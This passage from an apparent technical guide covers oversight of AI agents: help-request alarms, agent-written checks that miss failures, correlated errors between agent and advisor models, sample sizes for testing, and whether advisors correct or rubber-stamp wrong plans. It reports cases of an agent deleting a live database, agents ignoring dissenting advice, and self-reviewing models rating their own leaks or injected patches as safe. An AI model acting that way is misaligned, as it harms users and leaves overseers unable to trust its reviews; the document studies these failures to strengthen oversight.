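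The alarm caught 42 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, at a setting that raised false alarms on 6.6 percent of successful runs. A looser setting caught 61 percent, with false alarms on 16 percent of successful runs. The catch rate varied by task in a way that matters for irreversible actions. With the stricter setting, the alarm caught 61 percent of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22 percent in the browser and none in the media player or the document editor. It caught failures where the agent struggled for a long time, but missed those that were quick and tidy. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style, and nothing in its behaviour looked unusual.

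In the PocketOS deletion, the agent made a single call on a wrong assumption, which looks more like the document task than like a long struggle. This kind of alarm is most useful when an agent is visibly stuck. It also needs recalibrating when the agent changes. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers replaced the planner with a stronger model and kept the same threshold. All these numbers come from one agent and 71 failures.

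### Checks that an agent writes in advance

In another design, the agent decides in advance when to ask for help. It writes a program that does the job without a model, along with checks that call the agent back if something goes wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested such checks in two arcade games, a survival game, a simulated web service and AppWorld, a suite of simulated everyday apps. They let agents improve their programs until the programs scored highly, then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action does or delaying an observation. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

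The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52 and 55 percent of the failures in the arcade games, 64 percent in the web service and 89 percent in AppWorld. They caught all eight failures in the survival game. One check for Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

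A monitor that learned the normal range of various statistics from 20 ordinary runs did much better. It missed 5 percent of the failures in Seaquest, 18 percent in the other arcade game and none in the web service. But it had two weaknesses that one would expect from a distance rule. It often requested help needlessly, raising alarms in 52 to 69 percent of the cases in which the environment had changed but the program still worked. It also missed 61 percent of the failures in AppWorld, because it didn't record the features that had changed.

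After reading one paragraph of instructions stating that only a broken check would call it back, Codex missed 6 percent of failures in new Seaquest programs, down from 69 percent, and none in AppWorld, down from 95 percent. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 percent. An operator should therefore tell the agent what its requests are for, and then measure whether that helped.

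These percentages rest on limited evidence. Outside Seaquest, most of the first results come from three to six Codex programs per task, and five of the environmental changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures. When Cao and colleagues allowed for this, the lower end of the plausible range for the miss rate was 40 percent in Seaquest, 44 percent in the web service and 8 percent in the other arcade game. It was above half only in AppWorld. Of the 120 predictions they wrote down in advance, 69 held and 36 failed. One that failed was the prediction that Codex would keep missing failures after reading the extra paragraph. It is fairly safe to conclude that high scores don't guarantee good checks, but the evidence is too thin to give a typical miss rate.

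### Learning when to consult

A separate controller can also decide when to ask. Sowietzki and colleagues trained one that decides whether to consult an advisor before the agent's next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its work. Its decision depends on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error message, and whether the agent has already had advice. These make 24 possible situations, and the controller learns from past tasks whether consulting is worthwhile in each. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with at most four consultations per task.

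The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in software repair (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench), averaged over three runs of 40 or 50 tasks.

| Who decides when to consult | Software repair | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent works alone | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| The model that directs the agent | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
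| Chance | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| Fixed rule: every opportunity, up to four | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| Learned controller | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Not applicable: the advisor does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

Letting the model that directs the agent choose when to ask for advice worked about as well as asking at random. The model asked only about once every two tasks, and 64 to 77 percent of its requests came in the last third of the work, when an agent may already have done the damage.

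The learned controller's advantage over always asking is smaller than it appears. With a limit of four consultations, an agent that always asks uses them at the first four opportunities and has none left for the end. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, that agent's success rate in software repair rose by 20.7 points to 54.7 percent, above the learned controller's, with nearly twice as many consultations and at a higher cost. In customer service, the extra advice slightly lowered success. Asking more often helps with some work, and cost is the main argument against it.

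How much the controller improves safety depends largely on its training signal, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, minus a small penalty for each consultation. A task that fails because a test still doesn't pass counts the same as one that fails because the agent deleted a database. At the setting used in the table, if always consulting would mean ten consultations per task, the penalty for each is about 0.01 of a solved task. If consulting in some situation would prevent one deletion in every 1,000 times the situation arises, its benefit under this signal is 0.001, a tenth of the penalty, so the controller learns not to consult. An operator who thinks a deletion is as bad as 100 failed tasks would put the benefit at 0.1 and always consult in that situation.

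The controller also does not ask for help in any situation absent from its training, whereas Plaut and colleagues' rule has the agent ask when a case is unfamiliar. The controller records only errors that the tools report, so it misses a command that runs without error on the wrong volume.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained the advisor instead. They paused an agent at random points, had a small critic model write several critiques, let the agent continue after each one, and rewarded the critiques that led to success. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, this raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 22 to 47 percent. In the main tests, the agent decides when to call the critic, but the method does not train it to call at the right time. The agent's parameters stay fixed, and only the prompt encourages it to ask.

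They also compared letting the agent choose when to ask for help with having it ask at a fixed step, allowing one request per task. In several cases, picked to show that this can happen, the fixed step did better. In the clearest one, the success rate was 25.9 percent with the fixed step and 19.1 percent with the agent's own choice. The right step was hard to predict, though. With one agent, moving the request from the third step to the fourth raised success from 18 to 31 percent. Still, a fixed step ignores the agent's doubt, so these cases suggest that its doubt was a poor guide to when advice would help.

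Both methods reward finished tasks. They give good reasons to consult an advisor for productivity, but an operator who wants a safeguard would have to retrain them with a penalty for serious errors or test them separately on irreversible actions.

### Why a better advisor doesn't help

Even a perfect advisor left 300 errors in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, because the agent never asked about them.

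Cao and colleagues measured this effect by replaying ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. They expressed the work done as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change. In Seaquest, the share was 0.35 if nobody called the agent back and 0.46 if the program's own checks made the calls. Replacing the real agent with a hypothetical one that repaired everything perfectly, while keeping those checks, added 0.01. Keeping the real agent and replacing the checks with the outside monitor added 0.35. In the web service, the perfect agent added 0.03 and the monitor added 0.28. They allowed only one repair session per deployment, which inflates the monitor's advantage in Seaquest, but the advantage is still 0.21 if early calls carry no penalty.

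With a perfect advisor, agent A can correct 12 of the 60 errors. Agent B can correct about 25 with an advisor that is right on only 60 percent of the errors it sees, though that advisor may also spoil a few good decisions. Agent A's perfect advisor can prevent only one in ten of the irreversible errors. The operator can reduce the rest only by changing the agent or the help rule, or by blocking those actions until someone has reviewed them.

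## Measuring how often two models make the same mistakes

An operator who knows which of the agent's errors reach the advisor still has to find out how often the advisor is wrong in those cases too. Published figures for this kind of overlap range from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. Much of the spread comes from what researchers counted and which questions they used, so a figure means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

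### Why raw agreement misleads

Two models' results match on a question when both are right or both are wrong. A high match rate doesn't show that the models tend to make the same mistakes, because the rate depends on their accuracy even when their errors are independent. Suppose each model is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on only 50 percent.

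Raw agreement also changes little when the overlap in errors grows. If the two models with 90 percent accuracy shared half of their errors, they would make five times as many joint errors, but their results would match on 90 percent of the questions instead of 82.

### Three measures on one table

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people. It removes the matches that chance would produce:

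error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

The expected match rate is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates, which is 82 percent in the example above. The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same cases.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) replaces error consistency with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA's formula has the same form, but it counts two wrong models as agreeing only if they give the same wrong answer. It also takes into account the probability each model assigns to each option. For every question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits it 51 to 49,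 their top answers differ, but the sum is about 0.50. That is almost the same as the 0.51 for a pair that split 99 to 1 and 51 to 49 and chose the same option. CAPA calculates the agreement expected by chance from two hypothetical independent models that spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong.

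The table applies the measures to an agent that gets 100 of 1,000 four-option decisions wrong. Two candidate advisors, P and Q, also get 100 wrong each. The CAPA calculation here assigns probability 1 to each model's chosen answer.

| | Advisor P | Advisor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 810 |
| Only the agent wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Only the advisor wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 1 |
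| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 9 |
| Error consistency | 0.44 | 0 |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 20% | 90% |

Advisor P and the agent are both right or both wrong on 900 decisions, so their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. They give the same wrong answer on 10 of the 50 decisions they both get wrong, or 20 percent.

Under deferral, if the agent asked about all its errors, P would leave 50 of them uncorrected and Q only 10. Error consistency ranks the two correctly for this purpose, while agreement when both are wrong makes Q look much worse, because it ignores how rarely Q and the agent are wrong together. Under comparison, only joint errors with the same answer get through, 10 for P and 9 for Q. Error consistency doesn't depend on whether the wrong answers match. It would still be 0.44 for P if all 50 joint errors had the same answer,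 but comparison would then let through five times as many errors.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of error consistency. The measure can't be high when the two systems' accuracies are far apart, and it is always 0 if one system makes no errors. If an advisor gets 10 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, all of them among the agent's 100 errors, its error consistency with the agent is only 0.17, the highest value those two accuracies allow.

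Correcting for chance can discount shared errors that matter to an operator. CAPA's baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by estimating the baseline for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. This works well for testing whether two models resemble each other more than models in general do, but it gives less weight to mistakes that nearly every model makes, which do just as much harm. An operator therefore needs uncorrected counts of joint errors for deferral, and of joint errors with the same answer for comparison.

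### More accurate models share more of their mistakes

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on a public leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and models with a different architecture still seemed to show it.

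Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects a model's judgment of other models. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. A judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it was marking, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models, which deserve high scores. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version.

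In their last experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on examples labelled by weak models of 1 to 3 billion. Over 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the strong model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points from 75.1 percent. It gained more on tasks where the two models had been more different at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap. On test cases that the weak model got right and the strong one got wrong even after training on true answers, the strong model was right 42 percent of the time when trained on the weak model's labels. So a weaker model can supply correct answers that a stronger one would miss, which is a point in favour of weak but different advisors. All three results are correlations, and they note that proving cause would require a way to make a model less similar without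 making it worse.

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from the same leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark collection. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On the leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choice. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

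Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effects of accuracy, developer and architecture. For two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers, the predicted agreement is 60 percent. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, it is 74 percent. A shared developer adds 2 points. On the leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer nearly 7 and a shared base architecture nearly 8. Choosing an advisor from a different company is therefore a weak assurance that it will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

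The agreement rate is the share of joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how often joint errors occur. As models improve, the questions that both models still get wrong may increasingly be those with one tempting wrong answer, which would raise the agreement rate even as joint errors become rarer.

### Three forecasters and a missing baseline

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes answer to each of 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77.

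The models might have read about some outcomes during training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95 percent sure. After the 154 flagged questions were removed, the average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78. The check misses leaks that reached only one or two of the models, but the result suggests that leaks did not cause the correlation.

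The comparison with people is weaker. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors, but took that range from a 2014 paper and did not measure it on these questions. Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are independent. For example, two forecasters might ignore the questions and each pick random probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, because each outcome moves both errors in the same direction. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't establish a shared flaw without a human figure from the same questions. Better evidence of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

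### Evidence that models fail differently

Systematic errors matter most here, because a second run can't catch them. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, a model that got a question wrong on one set of documents was 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong on a new set as a model that had got it right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

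These errors rarely carried over to another model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to build an error detector. They had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations. They scored the detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so that 0.5 is guessing. On the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B in science questions, the model's own activations scored 0.825, and each of four second models improved on that:

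| Second model | Family | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

Model size mattered more than model family, but even a smaller model from another family helped. To use this method, an operator would need access to the second model's activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Most commercial advisors do not expose their activations, and an advisor whose activations contain a warning may still give the wrong answer.

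In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, which is still far below 0.90. Nogueira and colleagues found something similar in code, where stronger models' failures resembled other models' failures less than weaker models' failures did.

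An average can hide two different kinds of pair. Among the programs that Ron and colleagues collected, 158 pairs came from different coding agents and had both programs fail on at least one input. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of these pairs, and their failures had no positive correlation in another 50.

### Current models and agent tasks

Most of these studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones still share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.56, two judges that are each wrong 8 percent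 of the time would both be wrong on nearly 5 percent of cases, so each would share about 60 percent of its errors with the other.

The errors of these strong judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. The small models were still poor additions to a panel, because they were wrong about a third of the time. A majority vote of the three strong models was right on 93.3 percent of the comparisons, while a mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5 percent.

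In *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong. They shared 27 of those errors, or 77 percent. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so at least 25 of the 27 passages that both models got wrong were classified correctly by another model, but it is hard to know which one. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

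Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, provide the nearest current counterpart to the 9.6 percent figure. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example with the options shuffled or the wording changed. Sixty percent of the wrong answers hardly varied between versions. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 cases they both answered, compared with about 45 joint errors expected if the models were independent. Each model was consistently wrong on about 5 percent of all cases. If that rate held for the 4,264 shared cases, each model made some 220 such errors, and the other model was also consistently wrong on well over half of them.

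*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models as multi-step agents, each planning the same 157 robot tasks. Astra, the best of them, completed 126 and failed 31. Its most complementary partner, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 11 of those 31, so both models failed the other 20, or 65 percent of Astra's failures. The other eight models together completed five of those 20, and all ten failed the remaining 15. These figures overstate how much a real advisor would help, because they count every task that either model completed when working from the start, while an advisor usually joins after the agent has begun. However, each model had only one attempt, so some failures may have been mistakes it would not repeat. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models also behaved more alike as agents in financial markets.

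### How these results can all be true

Different measures of error overlap can give very different figures for the same pair of models. Suppose an agent makes 100 self-consistent errors and an advisor gets 50 of those cases wrong. The advisor gives the agent's wrong answer on 30 of the 50, but does so on every run for only 10. Counting joint errors gives an overlap of 50 percent (50 of 100). Kim and colleagues' measure gives 60 percent (30 of 50), and Tan and colleagues' definition gives 10 percent (10 of 100). Whichever measure is used, half of the agent's 100 errors remain if it defers to the advisor.

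The type of question also matters. Two models can give the same wrong answer more easily on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong answers, than on the trivia and science questions in Tan and colleagues' study, which had unlimited wrong answers. But answer options also help models reach the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that, without options, all the models in the pool were wrong on the same 12.7 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, a larger share than when they could choose from a list.

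The choice of models explains much of the remaining difference between studies. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, and so did Hossain and colleagues when they found the strongest correlations. Tan and colleagues' 9.6 percent comes from a model of 14 billion parameters and one of 70 billion, and when two models differ in ability, the stronger one usually gets right many of the questions the weaker one gets wrong. Nogueira and colleagues mixed strong and weak models and found the weak ones most alike, probably because weak models leave out the same obvious cases. On this evidence, an operator has most reason to worry when the agent and the advisor are both among the best models available, because such pairs share roughly 60 to 77 percent of their errors in current studies.

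### Measuring a particular agent and advisor

A published figure can't replace a test of the actual pair on the actual work. The test needs few runs of the advisor, because most of the information is in the agent's errors:

1. Collect the cases that the agent got wrong in the test of its help requests. Keep the irreversible ones and the confident errors in separate groups.
2. Give each case to the advisor with the information and tools it will have in production, but without the agent's answer. An advisor that sees the agent's plan may do worse, which requires a test of its own.
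3. Run the advisor several times on each case. Record how often it is wrong and how often it chooses the agent's wrong action.
4. Do the same with a sample of the agent's right decisions, to find out how many the advisor would spoil.
5. Have a person check every joint error by hand.

Errors on ordinary benchmark questions are a poor substitute for the agent's errors on the job. Nogueira and colleagues found that joint failures on ordinary inputs averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the level expected if models failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.4. A test of typical cases will therefore tend to understate the overlap in unusual ones, where an agent is more likely to need help.

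The hand check matters because when the answer key is wrong and both models are right, the test records a false joint error. If this happens on 5 cases in 1,000, there may be as many false joint errors as real ones. Automatic grading can cause the same problem. Chen's first grading program misread long-winded answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 points.

An operator who wants to add a second advisor should count the cases where the agent and both advisors all fail, because the overlap between pairs doesn't determine that number. Suppose each of the three systems is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. Exactly two systems might fail in three quarters of the cases and none in the rest, so that all three never fail together. Or exactly one might fail in three quarters of the cases and all three in the rest.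 Chen found that 67 real models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs predicted.

Tieman and Markou offer an easy way to shortlist candidates before testing them. They compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character occurs. Excess shared errors were about half as high in the least similar fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict excess shared errors on their own. The link between text similarity and shared errors is modest and was measured on test questions, so it can suggest which advisors to test first but can't replace testing them.

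### How many cases a test needs

Good models make few errors, and two of them make joint errors even less often, so a test that looks large can provide almost no evidence about the joint-error rate. For each result of a 1,000-case test, the table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate.

| Joint errors in 1,000 cases | Estimated rate | Range that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
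| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.37% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.02 to 0.72% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16 to 1.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.48 to 1.8% |
| 30 | 3% | 2.0 to 4.3% |

When a test finds only two joint errors, the highest plausible joint error rate is about 30 times the lowest. Chen's 5.2 percent comes from 17 failures in 330 problems, which is consistent with a true rate between 3.0 and 8.1 percent. The summary measures are just as noisy. Klein and colleagues found that an estimate of error consistency from 400 trials had a 95 percent interval about 0.2 wide. They advise at least 1,000 trials, preferably with both systems right about 75 percent of the time. An operator can't set a good agent's accuracy to 75 percent, which is another reason to collect its errors deliberately.

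Variants of a case don't count as new cases. Zhang and colleagues' 23,170 observations came from 800 questions, and thirty versions of the same staging-volume trap, with different names for the volume, are closer to one case than to thirty.

Testing directly for rare, serious errors is usually impractical. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 irreversible decisions a year, and the operator will accept one joint error a year, a rate of 0.01 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below this takes about 30,000 test cases if no joint errors occur, and about 47,000 if one does.

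The operator can reduce the testing needed by splitting the joint error rate into how often the agent is wrong and how often the advisor is wrong when the agent is. If the agent gets 0.1 percent of irreversible decisions wrong, or ten a year, the advisor can be allowed to miss one in ten of them. Testing the advisor on 29 of the agent's errors and finding no misses would show, at 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten. So would testing it on 100 errors and finding no more than four misses. The agent's error rate still has to be measured in ordinary work, though logs of past decisions may already contain enough cases.

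The 29 errors will mostly come from past incidents and deliberate traps, which may not resemble the next year's errors. If the traps are of a well-known kind, the advisor may recognise them from its training and look better than it is.

Rejecting an advisor takes far less evidence than accepting one. If the advisor shares 60 percent of the agent's errors, as the strongest current judges did with one another, it would miss six of the ten bad decisions a year even if the agent asked every time. Testing it on ten of the agent's errors is usually enough to reveal the problem, because such an advisor has only about a 1 percent chance of repeating two or fewer.

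## Testing whether the advisor corrects a wrong plan or approves it

The overlap test gives the advisor each case without the agent's answer. In real use, the advisor usually reads the agent's work and then judges its plan. An advisor that would have avoided a mistake on its own may accept the same mistake from the agent.

### What the advisor reads

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, an agent calls the advisor by sending an empty request. The server gives the advisor the agent's whole transcript, including its instructions, tool results and what it has written so far. The advisor has no tools, so it can't look anything up, and most of what it knows about the situation comes through the agent.

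If the agent has repeatedly written "the staging volume", the advisor starts from a description that already contains the mistake. If the agent never listed the systems that use the volume, the advisor has to notice a missing check, which is harder than spotting a wrong statement. An agent that words its own question can also ask the wrong one, and an advisor that correctly explains how to delete a volume may then help destroy a live database. Anthropic's design avoids this problem, but the agent still decides when to ask and what to look at before asking.

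Reasoning seems to sway a reader more than an answer alone does. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, showed a model another copy's response that disagreed with its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the answer multiplied the odds of the other copy's answer, relative to the model's own, by about 1.8 on average, while seeing the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. An advisor that reads an agent's full transcript sees both the reasoning and the answer.

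But hiding the transcript may also hide facts that the advisor needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges that couldn't see the source document behind an answer reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing scores 0.5. More capable judges did hardly better than less capable ones. Every judge that could see the document scored at least 0.775.

### The consultation test

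The following test measures how the advisor responds to the agent's plans and what the agent then does:

1. Collect wrong plans from the test of the agent's help requests, and add sound plans for similar tasks. Keep irreversible actions in a separate group.
2. Consult the advisor on each plan in three new sessions: with the question alone, with the question and the plan, and with the full transcript up to the request.
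3. Sort the replies to wrong plans into corrections, approvals, admissions of not knowing, and new errors. Count a reply as an approval if it repeats the agent's wrong action. Sort the replies to sound plans into approvals, objections and admissions of not knowing.
4. Give each reply to the agent in a sandbox, let it continue, and record whether it changes course.
5. Repeat step 4 with a reply that no advice is available.

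The test should use the agent's own plans, because a reviewer may spot another model's errors more easily. A person should sort the replies, or at least check a sample. Reading the replies can be difficult with commercial tools. When Claude Opus 5 is the advisor, Anthropic encrypts the advice, so the agent can use it but the operator's program can't read it. Steps 4 and 5 still work because they depend on the agent's actions.

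Checking only the cases in which the advisor changed something can miss errors that it left in place. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) replayed 48 reports on electricity demand to compare keeping the figure that a model had quoted with copying the result of its latest calculation. The two procedures disagreed on five reports, and checking those five was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each was right only eight times.

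### A worked example

Suppose an operator tests an advisor on 100 wrong plans and 100 sound ones, with these results:

| | Question alone | With the plan | With the full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans corrected | 55 | 38 | 30 |
| Wrong plans approved or repeated | 30 | 50 | 62 |
| Wrong plans, advisor doesn't know | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong plans, new error | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Sound plans approved | 80 | 92 | 95 |
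| Sound plans opposed | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Sound plans, advisor doesn't know | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A simple score is the approval rate for sound plans minus the approval rate for wrong ones. An advisor that approves everything or objects to everything scores zero. The score is 50 points with the question alone, 42 with the plan and 33 with the transcript.

In the earlier calculation, the agent asked for help on 200 wrong decisions and 800 right ones. If each of those actions needed this advisor's approval, the advisor would approve 60 wrong actions when given only the question and 124 when given the transcript. It would hold up 160 right actions with only the question and 40 with the transcript. For edits to a draft, the operator might reasonably give the advisor the transcript. For deletions, where a needless delay does little harm, giving it only the question is much safer.

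The ranking changes if the agent adopts whatever the advisor recommends. Suppose a person settles the cases in which the advisor doesn't know, and every objection to a sound plan leads to a wrong action. Then 176 errors remain when the advisor sees only the question and 158 when it reads the transcript, because with the transcript it objects to fewer of the 800 right decisions.

The agent may also ignore a correction. Suppose that, with the transcript, the agent changes course after 24 of the 30 corrections and stops in the 3 cases where the advisor doesn't know. This prevents 27 errors. But if the agent takes another look and drops 25 of the wrong plans when told that no advice is available, the advisor prevents only two more errors than no advice would. If the agent followed only 20 corrections, consulting the advisor would prevent 23 errors, two fewer than no advice.

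### Whether the agent acts on advice

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks that involved avoiding dangerous websites, online scams and unsafe code changes. The advisor, GPT-5, knew the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead. Helpful advice raised the average success rate by 19.9 points, and harmful advice cut it by 40.6.

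The agents could often tell helpful advice from harmful advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average was 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for harmful advice. The researchers propose a harness that estimates the value of the advised action in a separate context, without showing the advisor's argument, and weighs it against the agent's unadvised choice. This recovered 36.4 points under harmful advice but lost 17.2 under helpful advice. Mistakes from an honest advisor with a blind spot may be less persuasive than deliberately harmful advice, but the advisor doesn't need to be persuasive to approve what the agent was already going to do.

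An agent can also keep to its plan when the advisor disagrees. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), 20 of 186 rounds of review contained substantive advice. The agent altered or replaced its planned next step after 3 of the 12 reviews that departed from the plan, and after 30 of the 75 that confirmed it. The numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that dissent changed what the agent did.

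### Models that review their own actions

Many agents review their own work in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that they rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

In one experiment, GPT-5 rated software patches it had written. In a new conversation, it rated a patch that passed the tests above a patch that failed them 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the patch appeared in its previous turn and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose most for wrong patches, where leniency does the most harm. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated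 the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after the leak appeared as its own action.

Telling the model that it had written the patch wasn't enough to cause the effect. Ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. The effect came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was much stronger when the model had produced the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still reached 99 percent when it judged GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier turns. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

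Labels may matter more in other settings. Batra and colleagues found that marking a response as a model's own earlier opinion, without changing its wording, roughly doubled to quadrupled the odds of the model choosing the answer it supported. They tested small models and measured which answer the model chose, not how it rated an action.

A test that uses another model's errors can therefore make a self-reviewer look better than it will be in use. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and didn't study long agent runs, so the size of the effect in those runs is unknown. An easy remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there.

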